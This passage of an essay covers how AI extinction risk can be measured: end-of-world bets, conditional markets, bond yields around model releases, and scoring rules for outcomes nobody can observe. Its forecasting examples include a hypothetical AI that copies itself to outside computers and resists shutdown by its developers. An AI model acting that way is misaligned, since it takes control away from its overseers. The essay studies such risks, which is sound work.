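The lender also risks default. At 5% a year, Caplan could turn his $100 into about $189 without betting, so a 6% chance that Yudkowsky fails to pay in a surviving world would cancel Caplan's advantage. Under the terms, the debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir, but only if that person inherits more than $200 of value from him. Default becomes a bigger worry as the promised sum grows, and a lender would have little reason to trust a promise of $19,000 from someone who expects to be dead by the time it is due. Collateral would protect the lender, but it would defeat the purpose of the bet,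 because a pessimist who locks up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the world ends than if he hadn't bet.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes a similar wager with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. Because the loan lasts less than four years, Colbourn is paying at least 19% interest a year. With a 5% discount rate, he breaks even if the probability of doom is about 40%, so his acceptance is stronger evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's was.

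Still, no debt has to be repaid if humanity dies out. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at 8% would have no financial reason to pay Caplan 19%, unless he wanted the publicity. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks that people who took the view seriously would do so. Borrowing that much might make sense for someone who was nearly certain of doom, but someone who put it at 50% would see an even chance of having to repay the debt in the 2030s.

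### A conditional trade, branch by branch

A conditional market returns everyone's stakes if its condition fails. Suppose an exchange runs a market on whether a panel meeting in 2070 will judge the outcome of transformative AI bad, on the condition that it arrives by 2060. For each "bad" share, the buyer pays the price, the seller puts up the rest of the dollar, and the exchange holds the money until the market settles. Ben thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2060 and that, if it does, there is a 25% chance the panel will judge the outcome bad. He buys a share for 21 cents.

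| Branch | Ben's probability | What happens to his 21 cents |
|---|---|---|
| T doesn't arrive | 20% | he gets it back |
| T arrives and humans go extinct | 4% | nobody can collect |
| T arrives and AI rules over prosperous humans | 16% | he receives $1, if the panel agrees with him and the exchange still pays |
| T arrives and anything else happens | 60% | he loses it |

Ben profits only under AI rule, where he gains 79 cents. His expected gain (0.16 × 79) and expected loss (0.60 × 21) are both about 12.6 cents. He would lose the 21 cents in an extinction whether or not he bet it, so that outcome doesn't affect his choice. His break-even price is therefore 16 ÷ (16 + 60), or about 21 cents, although his P(bad | T) is 25%.

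The gap can be much larger. Suppose Ben raised his probability of extinction after T arrives to 50% and reduced his other two probabilities in proportion. His P(bad | T) would rise to about 61%, but he would still pay 21 cents. A conditional price can't measure the risk of outcomes that kill the traders. Even from a perfect price, a government could not learn what delaying T would do.

Ben must also consider whether the exchange will settle the question fairly. If he expects the panel to deadlock in half of the worlds under AI rule, so that the exchange voids the market and returns the stakes, his break-even price falls to 8 ÷ (8 + 60), or 12 cents. If he expects the panel to rule against him in those worlds instead, the price is 8 ÷ (16 + 60), or 11 cents. If voids were equally common in good and bad worlds, the price would stay at 21 cents, but a bad outcome seems more likely than a good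 one to disrupt a panel or an exchange.

Returning stakes without interest also distorts the price. The seller ties up 79 cents for every 21 that Ben does, so she loses more interest over a long wait and will ask for a higher price to compensate.

Readers need the creator's rulings on settlement to understand the prices on Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* The market returns all stakes if humanity is extinct, so, like Yudkowsky's market on an "okay outcome", it measures only how traders divide probability among the worlds where humanity survives. In one copy of the page, "benign superintelligence" was at 27%. When a trader asked about a clearly malign superintelligence that decided not to kill everyone, the creator answered that this would count as benign as long as humanity survived, even if many people had died. Another trader called that "an incredibly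 low bar" and joined in. The creator also ruled that "AI winter", then at 33%, would win if people were alive and politicians hadn't significantly restrained AI, even if superintelligence still seemed close.

### A market due to reopen in 2060

Another Manifold user tried to avoid tying up traders' play money until the outcome was known. In *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?*, traders could propose explanations and bet on them for about a week. The creator then voided every answer, which reversed all trades and returned everyone's play money. If humanity survives until 2060, the creator or another moderator is supposed to undo this and restore each trader's position. Experts will then grade every answer from 0 to 100%.

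The creator thought that similar markets mostly reflected the opinions of people willing to lock up play money indefinitely, and traders' guesses about one another's opinions. The new format was supposed to work like a poll that gives more weight to traders who stake more. But traders risk almost nothing by staking more if they get the money back within days, and one trader objected that bad answers had no consequences. In an ordinary market, prices move as news arrives, so traders with good judgement can profit long before the question is settled. The creator said afterwards that the experiment might not have produced much insight.

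Manifold's list from September 2024 also included a near-copy of its question about AI wiping out humanity before 2030. The copy stood at 12% and the ordinary version at 7%. Manifold was due to void the copy in 2027, so traders who thought 12% was too high could not earn anything by holding "no" until the end.

### What interest rates reveal about growth and extinction

Government bonds don't need a panel to settle them, and investors already trade them in enormous quantities. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should therefore contain information about what investors expect from AI. Their argument starts from a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule. With the chance of extinction written as a separate term, it is:

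r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

If humanity has a 2% chance of dying out within a year, savers have a 2% chance of never spending their savings, so they want about 2 percentage points more interest. They also want more interest if they expect to be much richer next year, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. In both cases people save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up.

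If ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. The same rise to 5% could mean either that investors expect growth to double to 4%, or that they expect growth to stay at 2% with a 2% yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to about a 45% chance over 30 years.

In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put figures on this. They assumed that transformative AI had a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year by the late 2030s. They also assumed that, if it arrived, it had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the 30-year rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or the market was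 badly wrong.

The rate their model predicts depends heavily on when AI arrives but hardly at all on whether it is safe. Raising the chance that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% increased the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be almost 14 times as rich, and with γ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them, compared with nothing after extinction. The two outcomes therefore have nearly the same effect on someone's decision whether to save today.

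Caplan has made a bet with a similar property. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. The odds reflect the two men's beliefs about whether AI will transform the economy, not whether either expects the result to be good.

Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi, where a new life-extending AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. But they found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of *everyone* dying.

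Other influences on interest rates can hide the signal or produce a similar one. People who fear a disaster they would survive may save more, which lowers rates. Greater uncertainty about growth has the same effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where households that are richer when AI arrives will control more of its labour. In that model, competition for wealth pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, even if investors don't fear extinction.

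A low interest rate might also be a mistake that nobody can correct in time. An investor who bets that rates will rise makes money when other investors come to agree, which they never will if a misaligned AI kills everyone overnight. Chow and colleagues accept this but note that it would require both a very sudden catastrophe and a very inefficient market.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures. If investors take transformative AI seriously, yields should rise under the Ramsey rule when a new model shows that AI is advancing faster than they had thought. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell after model releases. The first version of their study, in 2025, looked at releases from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025,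 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested, so chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, the figure was about 13%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

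They also used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases into two groups. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, and releases in the second had no clear effect.

In the study's simplest model, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome", meaning extinction or a post-scarcity economy, by 0.098 points. With γ = 2, both changes have the same effect on the interest rate, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098. If the chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points with each of 30 releases, it fell by about 2.9 points in total. It must then have started at 2.9% a year or more, which is nearly a 60% chance over 30 years. It is hard to believe that investors thought an extreme outcome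 so likely before ChatGPT appeared, and then much less likely as the models improved. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

One explanation is that AI may enrich some people and impoverish others. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account, the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. A related explanation is that the gains go to the rich, who save a larger part of their income and need somewhere to put those savings.

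*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, argues instead that faster growth makes government debt safer. When growth slows, US tax revenue falls sharply, while mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. Faster growth improves the budget for the same reason. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more. But if AI news made default less likely, the cost of insuring against a US default should also fall, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost.

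*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Investors therefore don't seem to treat all AI progress as the same kind of news. Perhaps they expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit the explanations based on inequality.

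### Prices that could separate growth from extinction

To separate growth from extinction, economists would need a second price that responds to only one of them. Andrews and Farboodi compare two government bonds that pay on the same date, one protected against inflation and the other not. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. Around AI releases, the ratio moved for the longer-dated bonds, although the evidence was only marginally significant. Changing fears of extinction therefore can't fully explain the fall in yields.

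The most useful addition would be a bond whose payout rises with the size of the economy. Dividing its price by the price of an ordinary bond with the same maturity date would give an estimate of growth in the worlds where people survive. Economists could then subtract that growth from the interest rate to estimate δ. Chow and colleagues list such bonds among the instruments they would like someone to create.

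In August 2026 five people bet on growth alone. Their *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether US output per person, after inflation, will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. The break-even probability is 60 ÷ 300, or 20%. MacAskill's side may need a somewhat higher probability to find the bet attractive, because they would win in a booming economy, when a dollar would matter less to them.

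Even with a good growth price, the estimate of δ would depend heavily on γ. Suppose the interest rate is 6%, ρ is 1%, and the growth price implies that g is 2%. If γ is 1, the remaining 3 percentage points are the yearly chance of extinction, or about 60% over 30 years. If γ is 2, only 1 point remains, or about 26% over 30 years. If γ is 2.5, the implied chance is zero. Chow and colleagues give a range for the usual estimates that corresponds to a γ from 0.5 to 5.

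A growth price also wouldn't help forecast bad outcomes in which people are rich. AI rule over prosperous humans would raise g and leave δ at zero. Bond traders certain of the future Ben fears could therefore set the same prices as traders who expected people to grow just as rich and stay in charge.

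## How forecasts can be scored when no outcome arrives

Proper scoring rules can score a forecast only once its outcome is known. A forecast of doom may never have an outcome that anyone can record, or may have one only after the forecaster has died. Bets and bonds have the same limit, since bettors and bondholders learn whether they were right only if something pays out.

Extinction also biases the scores that survivors see. Suppose Hana correctly gives extinction this century a 20% chance, while Ivo gives it 1%. Imagine 1,000 planets like this one, each with its own Hana and Ivo. Lower Brier scores are better.

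| | Planets | Hana's score | Ivo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 800 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Humanity dies out | 200 | 0.64 | 0.9801 |
| **Average over all planets** | 1,000 | **0.16** | **0.196** |

Hana is the better forecaster across all the planets, but Ivo has the better score on every planet where someone survives to check it. On those planets, a forecast of p gets a Brier score of p², which is best (lowest) when p is zero. Forecasters who care about their recorded scores therefore do best by saying 0% whatever they believe, so the Brier score is no longer proper.

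Survival isn't much evidence that Ivo is right, either. If half of the 1,000 planets face a 1% risk and the other half a 20% risk, 495 and 400 of them survive the century. A survivor who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now put the chance of living on a lower-risk planet at 495 ÷ 895, or about 55%. One could argue that even this is too high, since nobody could have observed anything but survival. Ten centuries of survival would raise the figure to 89%, but humanity hasn't lived through even one with transformative AI. Survivors also can't check whether extinctions happen a fifth of the time when forecasters say 20%, which is the test of calibration, because their records contain no extinctions.

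Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world, and Astral Codex Ten reports a suspicion that this affected the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers offered most of the prize money for other predictions, including whether intermediate steps such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange would happen, and what other participants would predict.

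### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, turned guesses about other people's forecasts into a scoring method. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If the other group's five members say 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%, the median is 4%. A forecaster who said 4% has a squared error of zero, and one who said 10% has a squared error of 0.06², or 0.0036. The organisers can calculate these scores as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

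Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) gives a reason for forecasters to report what they believe. If they all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer, as Karger and his co-authors show with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Three forecasters win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is stable, because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that others who did the work would reach the same number, only 500 million is stable.

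A forecaster might also ignore good evidence because she doubts the other team has seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

The method did well in a randomised experiment in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID cases in India. The researchers promised $100 to five people in each group, but each group had different rules for winning it. They also recruited 17 superforecasters. The errors below are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, which is set to zero, and lower numbers are better.

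| Group | How to win the prize | Median error of best guesses | Median error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | come close to the actual result | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | come close to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | come close to the actual result | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Forecasters under reciprocal scoring did as well as those under Brier scoring on best guesses and slightly worse on the full range, where people also gave high and low estimates. Both groups did better than the control group.

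The superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the actual results, which arrived within four weeks, so anyone trying to predict the panel's forecasts was indirectly trying to predict those results. In contrast, two teams forecasting extinction would each be trying to predict only the other team's forecasts.

A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks predicting how 13 policies would change the number of American COVID deaths. Nobody could ever observe most of these effects, so the prizes depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

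They agreed with one another, but their forecasts of deaths were too low. Their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the definitions differed.

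In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts this as a reason to favour the superforecasters' low figures. But participants may simply have assumed that others thought as they did. If seven people in a group of ten believe 0.5%, three believe 10%, and all of them make that assumption, the median is 0.5% and the seven score perfectly without knowing anything more about AI or about other people. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and advise caution until they have been validated against real outcomes.

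### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) takes a different approach. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k gets:

score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is this person's prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

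Honesty pays because people's own opinions tell them something about everyone else's. Suppose the question is "Does AI have at least a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100?" Everyone starts out thinking that the share who would say yes is either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. A person who believes the answer is yes treats her own opinion as one draw from the population, which raises her probability for 60% from a half to three-quarters. She therefore predicts that 50% will say yes. By the same reasoning, a person who believes the answer is no predicts 33%. If everyone is honest, the first term of the score is:

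| Answer | If 60% say yes | If 20% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 |

The forecaster who believes yes expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for saying yes and about −0.19 for saying no. The one who believes no expects 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. The score's second term doesn't depend on which answer they choose, so both do best by telling the truth.

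This requires a large group of people who start with the same view of how opinions are distributed and update it on their own opinions by Bayes' rule. Two people must also draw the same conclusion about everyone else if they share an opinion, and different conclusions if they don't. Even then, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that an honest answer scores best in expectation when others are honest too.

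The formula uses no information about AI, so if 60% say yes, "yes" earns 0.34 whether the true risk is 50% or one in a billion. A later version tries to find the true answer by picking the one that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong, so "no" turns out to be more common than predicted. This method works when some people know the answer and know that others don't. On AI risk, both the worried and the sceptical tend to think that they are the ones who know the answer.

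### Letting a later forecaster settle the question

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecast in place of the missing outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds whatever she knows, and states a probability. After every report there is a small chance that the market closes, and the last report then settles the payments for most of the earlier ones. With q₀ for the previous report, q for hers and r for the final one, a forecaster receives:

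payment = r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀)]

If she moves the forecast from 10% to 20% and the market closes at 30%, she earns about 0.13. If it closes at 5%, she loses about 0.08. She does best by reporting the average value she expects for r, the closing forecast. The final forecaster will know everything she knows and more. If she expects the extra information to raise the forecast as much as lower it, that average is her own belief.

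A forecaster might still be tempted to exaggerate, because later forecasters see her report and she earns more if they agree with a confident one. Starting from 50%, a report of 60% that matches the final report earns 0.02, while a matching 90% earns 0.37. The design therefore leaves a gap of k forecasters between anyone it scores and the final report used to score her, so that their information outweighs her influence. The last k people get a flat fee. If an organiser wants to score 40 forecasters on average and k is 10, the market should have a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each report.

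Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is again an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything, so forecasters have one less reason to agree without doing the work. But the assumptions are demanding, since forecasters must be fully rational, share the same starting beliefs, and have information that is independent of one another's given the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

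An ordinary market that settles on its own closing price lacks these protections. The creator of one Manifold market on the five AI worlds largely plans to settle it this way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. The review also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The researchers settled it on final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their accuracy isn't evidence that self-settlement works.

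### When the whole group is wrong

All three methods can reward people for honesty or agreement even when their belief is false. Suppose the true risk is 20%, Hana says so, and everyone else says 1%. Under reciprocal scoring, her squared error is 0.19², or 0.036, and she could reduce it to zero by saying 1%. In a self-resolving market, she loses 0.18 if she raises the forecast from 1% to 20% and later forecasters return it to 1%. Under the truth serum, if 2% of people share her view and everyone predicted 2%, both answers get zero from the first term. She isn't penalized there, but the score doesn't help anyone discover that she is right.

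An ordinary scoring rule would eventually reward a forecaster who was right when the rest of her group was wrong, at least on a question with an observable outcome, such as whether a flood will occur. Reciprocal scoring uses nothing from outside the group. Its formal model assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the true answer, which rules out a shared error.

Self-resolving markets can magnify a shared error. Suppose a market opens at 1%, and ten forecasters trade in turn, each having read a report that doubles the odds of disaster. If they think they have read ten independent reports, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the forecast reaches 91%. If they all read the *same* report, the odds should be 2:99, or about 2%. Every forecaster the market scores still makes a profit, because each moved the forecast towards its final value.

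Shared errors do happen in this field. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* examines 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Checking one group's forecasts against the other's wouldn't have revealed this error.

Scores also depend on which reference group is used. To score well on extinction from AI by 2100, a participant should have answered 0.38% if the target was the superforecasters' median and 3% if it was the AI experts' median. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Recruiting different people might have changed the target even if the evidence stayed the same.

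### When the question contains a verdict

Anna's 5% and Ben's 25% differ only because he counts AI rule over prosperous people as bad. Suppose the other team has six people who think like Anna and five who think like Ben, and all of them state their own views. The median, which serves as the "correct" answer, is 5%. If just one of the six shared Ben's values instead, it would be 25%.

If the two teams hold different values, they don't even have an obvious number to converge on. For example, if all the Annas are on one team and all the Bens on the other, the Annas might report 25% to match the Bens while the Bens report 5% to match the Annas, so neither team matches the other. Any number they agreed on would work equally well, and none would be the truth about whether AI rule is bad.

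A self-resolving market has a different problem, because Anna is supposed to treat Ben's report as information. If she sees his 25% and doesn't know about his values, she may conclude that he has evidence that extinction is more likely and raise her own forecast, although no such evidence exists.

The truth serum suits verdicts best, since Prelec designed it for questions of opinion. An organiser could ask people whether AI rule over prosperous humans would be bad, reward honest answers, and report that, say, 55% said yes. That figure would describe people's values rather than forecast an outcome. A survey that separates outcomes from verdicts could use reciprocal scoring for the outcomes and the truth serum for the verdicts.

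### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Even honest people may not have a stable number to report when the probability is very small. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds as "1 in" some number and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

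The second version changed two things at once, so the medians don't show how much each contributed. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader blamed the examples, which might pull answers down towards the chance of a lightning strike. Another expected the odds format to have a large effect by itself, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. To that reader, "0.1%" feels like a low estimate of extinction and "one in a thousand" feels like a high one.

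Neither median deserves much trust. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about 1 in a million over the next century, so 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes looks far too low. But the people who said 5% presumably hadn't calculated that figure either. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a known instability in such judgements. People mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their chance when asked about them.

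This is a reason to read survey medians of 1% to 5% cautiously. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will often write 1 or 5 in a box marked "%", because 0 seems to deny the possibility and 0.0001 looks eccentric. A median of 5% may therefore mean that a typical respondent wouldn't rule extinction out, rather than that she would accept a bet on it at 19 to 1. The difference between 1% and 5% may mean little. The experiment doesn't show that the risk is tiny, though, because the low answers depended on the format as much as the high ones did.

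An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters may be less suggestible than the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that they could be less suggestible and still shift their answers a lot, because the public's moved almost a millionfold. If, hypothetically, switching from percentages to odds cut the superforecasters' figures a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. A survey that randomly assigned experts to answer in percentages or odds could measure the actual reductions.

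Reciprocal scoring would not detect this problem. Two teams of ordinary people answering in percentages might agree on 5%, two teams answering in odds might agree on 1 in 15 million, and all four would earn their prizes. Squared errors also give forecasters little reason to be careful with probabilities near zero. If the other team's median is 0.38%, the penalty for answering 1% is only 0.00004, and the penalty for answering zero is even smaller. A penalty based on the ratio between the two numbers would make such differences count.

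Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A simulation can run a million times, so an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would happen about a hundred times, and an ordinary scoring rule could be used to distinguish a forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 from one who said 1 in 100. This practice could teach people to use small probabilities consistently, though they would still have to decide which one fits AI.

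## Whether questions that resolve sooner can stand in for the final outcome

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting whether an event will happen within a few years. The proposal is to choose an event that should make people more or less worried, then estimate the probability of a bad outcome both if it happens and if it doesn't. When the deadline passes, people are still alive to see whether the event happened, and each forecaster has already said how the result would change their estimate.

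Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and stop its developers from shutting it down. She will raise her catastrophe forecast to 30% if that happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because (0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 10%.

### How much a question can teach

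One way to measure how much she expects to learn is to average the squared changes in her forecast, weighted by their probabilities: 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010. An oracle who told her today whether the catastrophe will happen would move her forecast to 100% or 0%, for an expected squared change of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. By this measure, she expects to learn about 11% as much from the 2030 question as from the oracle. The 0.010 is also how much she expects the answer to the 2030 question to improve her Brier score on the final question.

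The Forecasting Research Institute uses a logarithmic measure instead, which it calls *value of information*. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain that it is the improvement a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score on the final question. If an answer moves her from p to q, it is worth:

q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

For the forecaster above, this is 0.154 if the event happens and 0.017 if it doesn't, and the average weighted by her probabilities is 0.044. The oracle would be worth 0.325 to her, so the question provides about 14% of the maximum.

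The two measures nearly agree here, but they can differ a lot when probabilities are small. One superforecaster in the institute's study put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, rising to 10% if a certain event happened, and gave that event a 0.5% chance. Asking whether the event will happen provides 25% of the maximum on the logarithmic measure but only 5% on the squared measure. The logarithmic measure gives more weight to a hundredfold increase in a tiny probability, even if the event that would prompt the increase is very unlikely.

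If a forecaster thinks the risk is tiny, a likely event can't raise their estimate by much. P(bad | event) can't exceed P(bad) ÷ P(event), because otherwise the risk from cases where the event happens would be greater than the forecaster's total risk. The median sceptic in the institute's adversarial collaboration put existential catastrophe at 0.12%. An event with an even chance of happening could raise that figure to 0.24% at most. An event could raise it to the concerned group's 20% only if the sceptic gave that event a probability of 0.6% or less. Forecasters often break this rule without noticing. Many of those surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues did so at first, and the survey software asked them to revise their answers.

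Two people can also learn a lot from the answer to a question without coming closer to agreement. The institute therefore uses a second measure, *value of discrimination*, which is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. Suppose Jonas puts the risk at 2% and Lena at 20%, and they consider two possible events.

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
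|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty talks collapse** | | | |
| Jonas | 50% | 3% | 1% |
| Lena | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| **An AI system resists shutdown** | | | |
| Jonas | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| Lena | 90% | 21% | 11% |

The gap between the two people's forecasts is now 18 points. The treaty talks will either widen it to 27 points or narrow it to 9, which averages 18, so they shouldn't expect the result to bring them closer together. The shutdown question will narrow the gap to 10 points whatever happens, because they expect different answers and one of them will be surprised. In general, each person expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, so two people who agree about how likely an event is can't expect its result to narrow the gap between them. The best questions for settling an argument are ones where the two sides expect different answers.

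Questions that resolve sooner and can stand in for the final outcome are hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, the best question for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups. Yet for at least half of the participants in each group, the Forecasting Research Institute found some question that was at least 5 to 10% as informative as knowing the final outcome. The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether people can align AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

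### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues asked whether interviews with experts could produce better questions than the ones people already forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Thirteen of the specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. Extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000, as in the 2022 tournament.

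Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by about 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. They repeated this for a date such as 2050, then for one such as 2070. Most trees therefore followed a path on which each event made extinction more likely. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, more likely ones.

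The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. For example, one interviewee had imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own lives in some area of administration. The staff wrote five conditions, any of which would count as this happening. One is that AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year. Another is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy. These conditions are much clearer than the original idea, but one might also be met if a government used AI to purge its opponents from the electoral roll, which has little to do with an AI takeover.

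Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions. The table shows five of the questions. "Risk multiplied by" is the average factor by which respondents would multiply their probability of extinction if the event happened.

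| Event and deadline | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Share of maximum value | Experts: risk multiplied by | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel finds the response ineffective (2050) | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet or housing (2030) | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
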